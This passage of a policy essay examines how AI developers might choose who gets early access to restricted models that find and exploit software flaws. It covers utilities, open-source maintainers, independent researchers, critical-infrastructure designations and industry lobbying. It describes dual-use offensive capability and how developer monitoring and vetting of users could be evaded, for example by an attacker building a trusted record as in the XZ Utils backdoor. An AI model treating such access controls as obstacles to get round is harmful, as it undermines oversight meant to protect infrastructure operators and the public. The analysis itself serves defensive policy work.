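All three are too new for anyone to know whether they make attacks rarer or shorter, and they are small relative to the need. The foundation has $10 million for up to 500 utilities, an average of $20,000 each, while the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, not counting other utilities. The Water Watch Center has participating utilities in 26 states, but there could be anywhere from thirty to three thousand of them.

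Free help does not necessarily include the strongest AI either. Accenture and Dragos are founding partners in Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, so they have a way to access its models. But the foundation offers utilities only monitoring, installation and training. That is probably the right place to start for a waterworks with no security staff.

The client still has to do some of the expensive work. Constantin notes that operators often cannot take industrial systems offline to patch them, so known flaws can stay unpatched for years. A provider can report a flaw in a pump controller, but to fix it the waterworks still needs a spare controller or a night when it can do without the pump. A utility without a place in a free programme also has to pay the provider's fees.

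Dependence on the provider is a more serious drawback. In July 2021, criminals exploited Kaseya software that managed service providers used to control their clients' computers remotely. The attack hit about 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and, through them, as many as 1,500 other businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close hundreds of shops because a supplier of its tills used the software.

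Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 waterworks each had their own login to a restricted model, and each login had a 2% chance of being stolen each year. The AI developer should expect four stolen logins a year. If one provider held the access instead, with a 1% chance of a breach each year, the developer should expect one theft in a hundred years. But that one intruder might also control the provider's connections to all 200 waterworks. A developer should therefore demand stricter security from a provider than from a single operator, and ask it to keep its clients' connections separate so that one stolen password does not open them all.

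The EU has a public version of this arrangement, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, made up of private security companies engaged in advance to help with major incidents. In its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission urges member states to convert their share of that help into vulnerability scans and automated tests. The Reserve mainly serves governments and critical sectors, so a small firm outside those sectors would probably get nothing from it. The Commission also asks ENISA to consider small companies when it writes guidance on AI threats, but those companies would still need someone to read the guidance and act on it.

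### Why shared code escapes a category built around services

Infrastructure law places duties on the organisation that provides a service. This works for a water supply, which comes from one operator and stops if that operator fails. An open-source cryptography library has no operator in this sense. Anyone may copy it, and each copy runs on the computer of whoever installed it. The volunteers who maintain the library often don't know who uses it, and they cannot switch it off. If they all resigned, the banks and hospitals that rely on it would carry on as normal until someone found the next serious flaw.

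Leaving volunteer-run open-source projects out of NIS2 makes sense, because volunteers who faced inspections, fines and 24-hour reporting deadlines might stop maintaining them. The exclusion causes problems only when an AI developer also uses it to decide who gets early access to its defence tools.

The Commission's plan cites a 2026 report by Black Duck, a company that audits software, in which 98% of codebases contained open-source components. In energy, 89% of codebases had a vulnerability that Black Duck rated as high or critical risk, as did 88% in healthcare. Black Duck sells tools for finding these problems, and attackers cannot reach every vulnerable component, but the figures still suggest that the hospital group's security depends heavily on open-source developers it has never hired. Most of them are unpaid, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses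 strategic risk* (2025).

### Open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates software and hardware products, created a legal role for some open-source organisations, called the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Non-profit foundations are the typical example. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but the Act exempts it from fines.

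The volunteers who maintain the cryptography library do not count as a steward, because their project is not a legal person. They could set up a foundation or ask an existing one to adopt the library. Steward status would then show that an organisation supports the software, but not how many systems depend on it. It would also give no right to use an AI model.

A steward has a legal name, staff and a security policy, so an AI developer could still vet it once and let it use the model on behalf of many volunteer projects. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes one such arrangement. Over three days in August 2026, the foundation's security and tooling teams scanned 230 source-code repositories with Mythos 5, which they had access to through Project Glasswing. They sent the findings privately to the volunteers responsible for each project.

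Before the scans, volunteer committees from 75 projects, with more than 180 repositories between them, each wrote a threat model. A threat model describes which parts of the software matter most, whom the software trusts and which risks it leaves to the people who install it. Scans that used one cost about a fifth less than scans without, because the AI spent less effort rediscovering deliberate design choices. They also produced fewer reports about risks that a project had already decided to accept.

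The foundation then ordered the findings by how soon a maintainer should act, taking account of how people use the software. Volunteers should not have to spend time on a severe flaw in code that nobody can reach. Critical findings came with a draft patch that had already gone through a separate review.

It is too early to call the exercise a success. The foundation reported few false alarms but did not publish the number of flaws found or fixed, and repairs were still under way. Anthropic had donated the computing capacity, so another foundation might not be able to afford the same scans, and a library outside any foundation would have had nobody to arrange them.

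The Cyber Resilience Act could also help such a library. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must report it to whoever maintains the component, and must share any fix it has written. A company that used an AI model to check its own product would therefore have to share some of the benefit with the volunteers.

The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software. *ORC's Joint Statement*, from an Eclipse Foundation working group on open-source regulation, argues that attestations could give manufacturers a clear way to pay for security work on the projects they use. The group wants different levels of attestation for different projects. An AI developer could accept the same attestation when it vets a project, as long as someone had checked the project's practices.

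### The EU's plan to match projects with sponsors

In its July action plan, the Commission also announced a Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign. ENISA is to draw up a preliminary list of open-source components that matter to critical infrastructure, then match their maintainers with sponsors. A sponsor could be a member state, an infrastructure operator, a manufacturer or CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions. Sponsors would, for example, lend skilled staff or provide AI models and tools.

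ENISA would start with the software that infrastructure uses and then identify the people who maintain that software, rather than looking for organisations that provide a service. The plan doesn't require a project to have a legal entity, so the cryptography library could take part as it is.

The campaign could also make better use of a designated organisation's access. A large bank that relied on the library could scan the code with a restricted model and send the volunteers a tested patch. It would first have to check that its agreement with the AI developer allowed it to scan code it did not own.

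Because the scheme is voluntary, a component that nobody wants to sponsor will get no help, however important it is. Sponsors are likely to prefer software they use themselves. A sponsor that finds a flaw knows about it before anyone else, so ENISA will need rules on how quickly sponsors must tell the maintainers and whether they may protect their own systems first. The Commission planned to launch a pilot in the last quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether the pilot has begun.

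Keeping an open-source library secure for ten years takes more than a few weeks of borrowed staff. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays for longer-term work on widely used open-source software. Tech.eu reports that the fund invested €23 million in more than 60 projects in its first two years, an average of less than €400,000 each. A proposed EU equivalent would have at least €350 million over seven years, or at least €50 million a year for the whole of Europe.

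The German fund also runs a Bug Resilience Program, which helps maintainers manage vulnerabilities. In *Join the Bug Resilience Program and get support for vulnerability management!*, Tarakiyee invited projects to apply at any time. Such a programme addresses maintainers' shortage of time more directly than another source of bug reports would.

The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* argues that Europe must treat open-source security and rapid patching as critical resilience infrastructure. This is a persuasive reason to spend money. But if legislators took it literally and brought open-source projects under NIS2 as essential entities, the volunteers would take on the duties as well as the status.

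### Receiving scan results without using the model

The cryptography library could get help soonest from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. A core maintainer applies through a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to shared code. Anthropic considers how many people use the project, how exposed it is to attack, its age, how often its maintainers update it, its licence and its score on a public index of how critical projects are. It normally turns down new projects and forks (separately developed copies of existing software). An established cryptography library that handles data from strangers would have a strong application.

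The service gives maintainers scan results but no direct access to the model. Suppose a scan finds that a library accepts certain forged certificates. Its maintainers receive an explanation, an input that demonstrates the flaw and some possible fixes, which an experienced programmer can work from. But they cannot ask the model whether a fix would break older devices, or whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the code. For that they would need direct access, which they could apply for under the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program.

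Direct access also brings more work. A volunteer would have to prove their identity, protect a login and learn to instruct the model well. Someone who only receives reports does none of this and cannot use the model against another target, although they must still keep unpatched flaws secret.

| Route for an open-source project | Who instructs the model | What the maintainers get | Main weakness |
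|---|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner | Anthropic | Reports that no person has checked | Maintainers must sort real flaws from mistakes |
| A foundation with access, such as Apache | The foundation's staff | Findings in order of urgency, with patches for critical ones | Projects outside the foundation miss out |
| A sponsor in the EU campaign | The sponsor or the maintainers | Staff time, tools or patches | Nobody has to volunteer |
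| Cyber Verification Program, lowest tier | The maintainers | Use of the model for defensive work | Volunteers must apply, keep logins safe and do the work themselves |

KIberblick argues that OSS Scanner solves a problem for Anthropic by leaving maintainers to sort the reports, and that the tool's value to maintainers depends on how much time they have. This criticism is fair, because sending reports without a human check shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to others. Constantin adds that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000, so volunteers who lost weeks to a mistaken report could recover very little.

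Maintainers are repairing more of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported, through this service or otherwise, but they are still falling behind. According to Anthropic, they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them by 22 May, or 6%. By its 2 November count, that share had doubled, but the number of flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

For a volunteer project with little time, the Apache arrangement is better than raw reports or a login because someone else does the sorting. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security could pay for more of this, but it is starting with a few large pilot grants. A two-person project will therefore probably benefit only if a bigger organisation takes it on.

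### Why no infrastructure category fits an independent researcher

Independent researchers look for flaws in software that other people write and run. No service would be interrupted if one of them stopped working for a year, so a test based on service interruptions gives them no weight. NIS2 lists research as a sector, but defines it as organisations that mainly carry out applied research for commercial use, and an individual would fall below the size threshold anyway. The Commission's planned guidance on access mentions "research actors" without specifying whether an individual can be one.

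NIS2 requires each member state to name a national incident-response team to which anyone can report a vulnerability, anonymously if they wish. The team can act as a go-between with the manufacturer. Researchers in the EU therefore have an official place to report flaws, but they have no official status that would help them get tools for finding flaws.

Evidence on how many vulnerabilities independent researchers find is incomplete, partly because public records may name the finder without listing an employer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers about three years of payments to people who reported flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities patched in Chrome and 24% in Firefox. Some of the finders worked for security companies, so the independent share must have been smaller. The figures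 also long predate AI models that find thousands of flaws.

Now that AI models find so many flaws, independent researchers may matter more for what they choose to examine than for how much they find. A manufacturer has little reason to look for flaws in a router it stopped selling five years ago, even if thousands of homes and clinics still use it. It may also call an embarrassing flaw minor. An independent researcher can test the old router and dispute the manufacturer's rating of a flaw, if the AI tool's terms allow both.

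Johnson reported that when Anthropic first offered Claude Code Security to testers, it required them to agree to scan only code that their company owned and had the right to scan. The terms excluded other companies' code and open-source projects, and so almost everything an independent researcher works on. Requiring ownership is a simple way to stop people from looking for flaws in a competitor's product, but it makes less sense for open-source software, whose licences let anyone read, run and test a copy. The Cyber Verification Program now accepts individual researchers, which makes their personal record more important.

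### How a researcher can show good standing

A developer cannot look up an independent researcher in a regulator's files, but other people will often have seen the researcher's work.

| Evidence | What it can show | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisories that credit the researcher | The researcher has found real flaws | Favours people with long public careers |
| Record on a bug-bounty platform, where companies pay for reports | How companies rated the reports, and whether the researcher kept to the rules | Some of the work may be confidential |
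| References from maintainers | How the researcher behaved before a patch was ready | Friends may vouch for each other |
| A university, foundation or company as sponsor | Someone else accepts responsibility | Excludes people without connections |
| Confirmation from a national response team | An official has dealt with the researcher's reports | Teams would have to agree to provide it |

The number of flaws a researcher has reported is becoming less informative because, as the Apache Software Foundation points out, anyone can now run a capable model on a project and forward its output. Ten serious flaws that maintainers have confirmed are better evidence than 500 unchecked reports.

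How the researcher handled a flaw they found is better evidence of intent. Suppose someone discovered two years ago that the cryptography library accepted forged certificates. They privately told the volunteers who maintain it, waited three months for a patch, helped to test it and only then published the details. They could have sold or exploited the flaw during those months. The volunteers have no designation, but their reference is more useful on this point than one from an essential entity that has never worked with the researcher.

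A sponsor can provide the supervision that a self-employed researcher lacks. A university could provide a secure computer, approve each project and keep a record of what the researcher tested. If the researcher broke the rules, the university could disable the computer the same day. A letter confirming only that the researcher once studied there would add almost no supervision, so a developer should ask what the sponsor will do.

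These requirements are hard for newcomers to meet. A talented 22-year-old may have no advisories, references or university post. An AI developer could start by checking the person's identity and giving access to the functions that are hardest to misuse, such as explaining a known flaw, then allow more as maintainers confirm the person's reports. That takes longer than approving an established expert, but without such a path the same few people would keep getting access.

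### The case for excluding researchers, and the reply

The proposal for differential access would cut off independent researchers early as models became more dangerous, partly because they are hard to supervise. They have no employer to inspect their laptops and no regulator to fine them, and they can sell a serious flaw they find to a broker instead of reporting it.

An attacker can also build a good record deliberately. In 2024, a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had put it there after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Someone that patient could have collected most of the evidence in the table above.

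But Andres Freund, the engineer who caught the intrusion, discovered it while trying to find out why logins on his test machine had become slow, not while checking XZ Utils for a security programme. He worked for Microsoft, so he was not an independent researcher, but the case shows the value of curious people looking at software that is not their responsibility. Excluding outsiders from AI tools would leave fewer people able to do that, while criminals could still use open models without anyone's approval.

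A designation would not remove the danger of a dishonest individual either, because someone working at an essential entity could also misuse a restricted model. Their employer can supervise them, which is an advantage, but a developer can do some of the same supervision by monitoring how approved researchers use the model. The developer should immediately cut off anyone who says they study open-source libraries and then asks for help breaking into forty companies' login pages.

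The proposal for differential access included a scheme in which a developer would let many researchers use dual-use functions, including writing exploits, to improve open-source security, and would manage and monitor their work. This seems reasonable for confirming flaws, where most of the benefit lies and a false refusal wastes a volunteer's time. It is harder to justify for a model that can carry out a whole attack unaided, because monitoring may detect misuse only after the damage is done.

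For such a model, the same proposal suggests letting vetted researchers work in a secure environment under supervision. The developer could install the model and the software under test on offline computers it controls. The researcher could prove that a flaw was real and leave with a report, but could not copy the exploit. This would work well for the cryptography library, which anyone may install, but less well for the abandoned router, because the manufacturer might refuse to give the developer the router's software.

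## How lobbying shapes who is designated and who gets access

Companies have lobbied over critical-infrastructure categories for more than a decade, mostly to stay out of them. Designation has usually brought duties, such as reporting incidents and submitting to inspections, and few benefits. If AI developers gave designated organisations early access to restricted models, some companies would have a reason to lobby for designation instead.

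So far this reversal is only a prediction. No bank, utility or trade association is publicly known to have sought a designation to get access to an AI model. Companies' attempts to avoid designation are much better documented, and they give some idea of what would happen if one list were used to decide both who has duties and who gets access.

### How lobbying could distort a shared list

Suppose a designation brought both NIS2-style duties and access to a restricted model. The table gives invented figures for what each would be worth per year to the five invented organisations.

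| Organisation | Cost of the duties | Value of access to the organisation itself | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | €300,000 | €50,000 | Stay out |
| Food producer | €80,000 | €5,000 | Stay out |
| DNS provider | €60,000 | €150,000 | Get in |
| Water-software vendor | €100,000 | €200,000 | Get in |
| Cryptography library | More than volunteers could manage | No income | Nobody to lobby |

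The hospital group would rather give up the model than accept the duties, even though those duties benefit its patients. If it and similar groups persuaded legislators to raise the size threshold, they would avoid inspection, but any hospital that could have used the model well would also lose access.

The software vendor would instead lobby for a new category covering software publishers. If legislators wrote that category broadly, thousands of small firms whose programs control nothing important would have to report incidents, and AI developers would have thousands more applicants to admit or check.

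Officials could distort the list too. A regulator who wanted to inspect more companies would also have to make more of them eligible for the model, and one who wanted to limit access to a dangerous model would have to leave some companies unregulated.

In each case, companies would lobby harder the more the designation was worth to them, which may have little to do with how many people depend on them. The cryptography volunteers would earn nothing from a repair, however many people it protected, and they have nobody to lobby for them in Brussels or Washington.

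Some American businesses have tried to be treated as critical before, citing CISA's 2020 guidelines on critical workers because they wanted permission to stay open. Nearly every business valued that permission, but fewer would want a model that finds software flaws.

Showing that a company asked for a change is much easier than showing that its request caused the change. American lobbying disclosures name the client, the subject and the agencies contacted, but don't have to state what the client wanted. The best evidence of influence is an official's statement that a request changed the text, but such statements are rare.

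### The exemption for commercial information technology

Section 9 of *Executive Order 13636* (Federal Register, 2013) created the confidential "greatest risk" list and forbids the Secretary of Homeland Security to include "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services" on it.

Three weeks after President Obama signed the order, *Google, Apple and Microsoft may be exempt from Obama's cybersecurity order* (Engleman, 2013) reported that a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, had lobbied for the exclusions. David LeDuc, the group's policy director, argued that the order was not meant to dictate how individual products behave and warned that different security rules in different countries could become trade barriers.

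The idea was older than the order. In February 2012, *The Great Cybersecurity Carve Out?* (Rosenzweig, 2012) described a similar exemption in a leaked draft of a Senate bill, covering hardware, software and services such as installation and repair. Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, could not see a good reason for it. He wondered whether Congress was nervous after a recent fight over internet piracy bills, whether an interest group had got its way, or whether there was a technical reason he did not know.

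That bill stalled in August 2012. Its sponsors had already made its security standards voluntary, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still opposed it. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2012) put most of the blame on the Chamber.

The White House then worked on an executive order. Its officials met technology trade associations and the Chamber in the weeks before a new draft leaked in November, according to TNW's *Legislative options dead, a fresh draft of the executive order on cybersecurity* (2012). A reader's comment under Techdirt's *Here We Go Again* (2012) quotes the draft as exempting commercial information technology products. The final order exempted consumer services as well.

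The general test also became narrower. Carlton Fields' *The White House is Finalizing an Executive Order on Cybersecurity* (2012) quotes a leaked draft that covered infrastructure where an incident could have a "debilitating" effect. The signed order requires "catastrophic" effects. The law firm said several provisions in the draft resulted directly from meetings with business leaders. Industry therefore probably influenced the order, but the known documents do not show that officials wrote the technology exemption because the software association asked for it.

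Telephone companies wanted the exemption removed. Marcus Sachs of Verizon told Engleman that email was obviously critical, and that the order left out the people who create vulnerable products. Verizon had a commercial motive, since telecoms companies did not want to bear regulatory costs that technology companies avoided. But Sachs's argument was reasonable, because infrastructure operators depend on software they cannot fix themselves.

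Because of the exemption, an AI developer that relied on the "greatest risk" list to choose who got early access could have missed Apple, Google and Microsoft. Engleman named all three as companies whose products might be exempt, and all three later became launch partners in Project Glasswing.

The exemption was still in place in 2017. President Trump's cybersecurity order that year used the same section 9 category, and CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, stressed that commercial technology remained outside it.

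### The failed law on systemically important entities

In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to recommend cybersecurity policy, proposed that companies controlling the most important infrastructure get priority help from the government and some protection from lawsuits after an incident. In return, the companies would have to show that they had adequate security. Nextgov's *Finance Sector Deals Latest Blow to Cyber Solarium Construct Teetering in NDAA* (2022) calls this the commission's "grand bargain".

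In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a weaker version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Homeland Security would have identified up to 200 "systemically important entities", which would have had to report on their critical systems, suppliers and software, among other things. The amendment provided for closer cooperation with intelligence agencies but no protection from lawsuits.

Banks were among the first to object. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Senate to reject establishment of duplicative ‘systemically important’ designation* (2022) reports that two banking associations asked senators to leave out the designation because it would duplicate existing oversight. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and 17 other trade associations, including groups representing gas, oil, telecoms, healthcare technology and water, asked two Senate committees to reject the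 amendment.

The associations complained that the benefits the amendment's supporters promised "do not appear in the legislation". They wanted protection from lawsuits, a federal law overriding state cybersecurity rules, and closer work with agencies able to disrupt foreign hackers. This suggests that at least some of them might have accepted a designation on better terms. Early access to a powerful AI model could have been one of those terms if such models had existed in 2022.

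A weaker objection came from the banks and BSA, a software trade association, which argued that the government already had a process for identifying these entities. But as Nextgov pointed out, the 2013 order barred officials from designating commercial information technology. The process therefore excluded many products made by BSA's own members.

Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, was particularly annoyed with the banks. The amendment would have accepted existing regulation as the standard for their industry, and it was aimed mainly at less regulated businesses that banks rely on, such as cloud and water companies. The banks could have gained from the duties placed on other companies, but they worried about how the government would use and protect the information they gave it.

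The lobbying changed the draft. Representative Mike Gallagher, who worked on it, said legislators had made "a good faith attempt to meet them halfway". According to Washington Technology's *Industry objections spur changes to cybersecurity provisions in defense bill* (2022), the new version included a way to deal with the duplicate reporting that financial companies had complained about.

The evidence that lobbying killed the proposal is weaker. Nextgov's *Key Cyber and Tech Provisions Included—and Excluded—from the Final NDAA* (2022) reports that the final bill omitted it "after opposition from industry". But the Senate committee's version did not include it, and negotiators also dropped less controversial provisions, such as a five-year term for the director of CISA. Industry opposition probably helped defeat the proposal, which might have failed anyway.

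The victory lasted only until 2024, when President Biden instructed CISA, in National Security Memorandum 22, to list systemically important entities without waiting for Congress. The memorandum could direct federal help to these entities, but only Congress could give them the protection from lawsuits that the associations wanted.

### Election officials who opposed a voluntary benefit

In January 2017, Homeland Security made voting machines, voter databases and related systems a subsector of the existing government facilities sector. The designation gave state and local officials priority for federal cybersecurity help if they asked for it, and imposed no duties on them. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure*, Johnson (2017) insisted that this meant no federal takeover or regulation, but acknowledged that many election officials disagreed with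 the decision.

In February, the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) passed a resolution against the designation. Its members, many of whom run elections in their states, argued that the Constitution leaves elections to the states and that Homeland Security had not answered their questions. They also cited a September 2016 letter in which the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate opposed using a designation to control how states run elections.

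The officials who had voted for the resolution continued their effort by lobbying their states' members of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *State officials not done fighting federal intrusion into local election systems*. In June, Lawson (2017), then Indiana's Secretary of State, said in *Statement Before the U.S. Senate* that a bipartisan majority of secretaries of state supported a push to rescind the designation. Lawson also complained that explaining elections to Homeland Security had used up limited resources.

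They did not succeed. John Kelly, President Trump's first Secretary of Homeland Security, told a House committee in February that he intended to keep the designation, and he still supported it in June. By then, senators were hearing evidence that Russian attackers might have targeted 21 states.

This dispute suggests that benefits won't always make organisations seek designation. The election officials feared losing control and did not believe that a federal designation would remain harmless. A town waterworks might turn down free AI help for the same reasons, particularly if it expected inspections to follow.

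### The campaign for a space sector

Space companies disagree about whether they want a designation. Satellites support navigation, banking and electricity grids, but space is not one of the sixteen sectors. In April 2023, CSC 2.0, the successor to the Solarium Commission, recommended that the White House add space, with NASA as the lead agency. Members of Congress introduced a bill in July, and *New Bill Would Classify Space as Critical Infrastructure* (Gorman, 2025) reported another attempt in February 2025.

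The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents more than 320 companies, opposed designating space as critical infrastructure. Payload's *AIA Argues Critical Infrastructure Designation Would ‘Adversely Affect’ Space Industry* describes a 2023 letter from the association's president, Eric Fanning, to the National Security Advisor. Fanning warned that companies could face new requirements without new federal money, and that small businesses might suffer most. He also argued that space is a domain like the air or sea, and that existing sectors cover much of the industry.

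Another trade group, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, wanted the designation. It argued that protecting satellites would also make the sectors that depend on them more secure, according to MeriTalk.

President Biden kept the sixteen sectors in 2024. In Via Satellite's *It's Unanimous* (2026), Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that both the Trump and Biden administrations had seriously debated the idea, but that it failed largely because companies feared heavy regulation. He thought many of them wrongly expected a designation to bring bank-style rules automatically.

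This is better evidence than a result that matches a request, because Braun had worked in the White House. But it is one person's recollection, and in the same article Karen Schwindt of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave a different explanation, that space is hard to separate from the other sectors because it supports all of them. Fanning had made a similar argument, so officials may have found part of the industry's case convincing rather than simply giving in to pressure.

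The campaign to designate space as critical infrastructure continued in November 2026, when *Space Critical Infrastructure* (Overell and Fixler, 2026), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made the case to Congress. Within days, RNTF, a satellite navigation group, promoted the report in *Make Space a Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Even if Congress agreed, satellite companies would gain no automatic right to an AI model, because Executive Order 14409 does not use critical-infrastructure sectors to choose trusted partners.

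### Unfinished disputes over incident reporting and NIS2

The debate over how many companies should have to report incidents under CIRCIA began before CISA published its proposal. Bernstein (2024), then a law student, argued that the agency should not make every satellite operator report incidents, because not all of them support critical infrastructure. He thought a narrower rule would encourage companies to comply.

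Many companies have since objected to the proposal's breadth, but nobody can tell whether their objections changed who is covered until the final rule appears. The evidence should then be better than in most lobbying disputes, because American agencies have to respond to significant comments when they issue a final rule. Readers will be able to compare the 2024 criteria, the companies' requests and CISA's reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

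The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would amend NIS2, attributes its planned changes to scope and duties partly to "Member States and businesses' requests", but does not link particular changes to particular companies. It refers readers to a companion proposal for the results of consultations.

Not all businesses wanted the directive to cover fewer companies. Eurosmart, the digital-security association, asked to keep small DNS providers in it. Like Verizon in 2013, it was asking for obligations on other companies. Suppliers of security products have a commercial interest in customers being required to protect themselves, though that doesn't make the request wrong.

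The proposal is not yet law, so the requests may have influenced a draft, but they have not changed which organisations the directive covers.

### Lobbying over AI models in 2026

After industry complaints in May 2026, the White House postponed signing an executive order on powerful AI models. President Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, two weeks later, on 2 June. An earlier outline had asked developers to give the government access to models 90 days before release. The signed order reduced this to 30 days.

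Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the White House had dropped the earlier version after complaints of overregulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) linked the order's postponement to industry concerns. The two articles are good evidence that companies influenced the order as a whole. Neither names a company that asked for 30 days instead of 90, so the reason for that cut remains unproven.

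AI developers gain most from the shorter period because they can release their models sooner. The effect on infrastructure operators is mixed. A hospital that became a trusted partner might get a model earlier, but government agencies would have had less time to study its dangers and warn the hospital about them.

Even less is known about how companies influenced the framework that followed. Both the framework and the edits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google requested are secret, so outsiders cannot check which requests were granted.

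People could easily draw the wrong conclusion about lobbying from how the White House's AI framework treats open models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, favours models that anyone can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met the President and the Commerce Secretary the week before officials presented the framework to companies. People familiar with the framework later said it did not cover open models. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced this decision, but the public does not know what he requested or whether officials had already decided.

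*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that ENISA and other European authorities got restricted access to Mythos after officials in Brussels lobbied Anthropic for it. The lobbying may well have helped, but Anthropic was also extending the project to more than fifteen countries in June and might have admitted a large public cybersecurity agency anyway.

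The European Commission had good reason to ask for ENISA to get access, since the agency advises governments and companies across the EU. But the Commission's success is in some tension with its complaint that developers choose recipients without enough transparency, because a 300-person hospital group could not have sent a senior EU official to argue for its access.

Companies that want access to a restricted model have had little reason to seek a designation first, because Anthropic and OpenAI accept applications without one. American officials appear to have chosen at least some trusted partners from AI developers' customer lists, so becoming a customer may have helped more than joining a critical sector would have. A company's request to an AI developer is also harder to trace than an attempt to change the law. American lobbying disclosures cover contact with government, so they would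 not include a bank's request to Anthropic for access.

The incentives would change if a developer reserved places for essential entities, or if officials began choosing trusted partners from the list of systemically important entities. Companies would then know which category to seek, and the largest would already have lobbyists.

### Safeguards against undue influence

Section 9 of the 2013 order already has several safeguards. Besides the yearly review and the right to ask for reconsideration, it requires officials to use "consistent, objective criteria" and to tell owners why their infrastructure was listed.

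These safeguards suit a list that companies want to avoid. Owners left off the list get no notice or explanation. Others can submit information, but the right to reconsideration applies only to infrastructure that officials have identified. When the main benefit was faster security clearances for staff, few companies had reason to complain about being left off. A list that controlled access to an AI model would need to protect rejected organisations as well.

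#### Published criteria

Published criteria do not prevent favouritism. In the 2013 order, the technology exemption comes immediately after the requirement for objective criteria. But because the order was public, Verizon and AT&T could object within weeks. Companies outside the process cannot read the White House's AI framework, so they cannot object if it contains a similar exemption.

Officials should also publish significant requests to change the criteria, naming who made each one and explaining what it changed. The European Commission's reference to "businesses' requests" would be much more informative if it named the businesses that wanted small DNS providers removed. If a request contains sensitive details about a network, officials could withhold them and still publish the change the company wanted.

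#### Written reasons and quick appeals

Written reasons make it harder to refuse an organisation because a competitor has better connections. The hospital group can respond to a finding that its login controls are too weak, but not to a bare statement that it is unsuitable. Some refusals may rest on secret intelligence, such as evidence that a foreign government controls the applicant. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check that evidence without showing it to the applicant.

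Appeals would have to be fast, because one that took a month would have been useless during OpenAI's 13-day restricted release of GPT-5.6. Someone not involved in the original decision could review an urgent case within two or three days, while the developer kept the restricted functions switched off.

Formal appeals also tend to favour organisations with lawyers. A large bank could write a detailed challenge overnight, while the food producer's one computer specialist would have to write one between other jobs. A short form and a named person to call would help small applicants more than an elaborate procedure.

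#### Review dates

An exemption should expire unless officials renew it and give their reasons. The 2013 technology exemption has no expiry date, so its supporters have only had to prevent changes to it. If it had been set to expire after three years, officials who wanted to keep it would have had to explain why the software that runs most computers should still be exempt.

Frequent reviews give lobbyists more chances to influence who qualifies. Officials could review the general criteria every two or three years and check individual users more often. A hospital could then renew a login without having to argue again that hospitals should qualify.

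#### Separate lists for duties and access

Separating regulatory duties from access to the model would do most to prevent the distortions in the invented example. Legislators would decide which organisations must report incidents and submit to inspection, while a separate list, with its own criteria, would set out who could use the model. The hospital group could then argue for lighter regulation without risking its access, and the water-software vendor could seek access without asking Congress or the EU to regulate every software publisher.

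Supporters of the Solarium Commission's bargain could object that this gives away a useful incentive, because companies that want the model badly enough may accept duties they would otherwise resist. But the duties needed to use a model safely are different from those needed to run a hospital safely. A developer can require strong login controls and monitoring as conditions of access, and legislators can require hospitals to report incidents whether or not they want the model.

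There is some evidence that organisations cooperate more readily with a body that cannot regulate them. Bertuzzi reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured evaluation of their models by the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power, while technology companies disputed whether EU rules applied before a model reached the market. Another body must still be able to enforce companies' duties, because if companies could choose to deal only with the body that helps them, nobody could make them fix a serious problem.

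Companies would still lobby over the separate access list, and the largest would still have the advantage, but successful lobbying would not also change who must report a cyberattack. Officials would have to look for useful defenders who never ask for access, such as the volunteers who maintain the cryptography library. ENISA's planned list of important open-source components could help officials find them.
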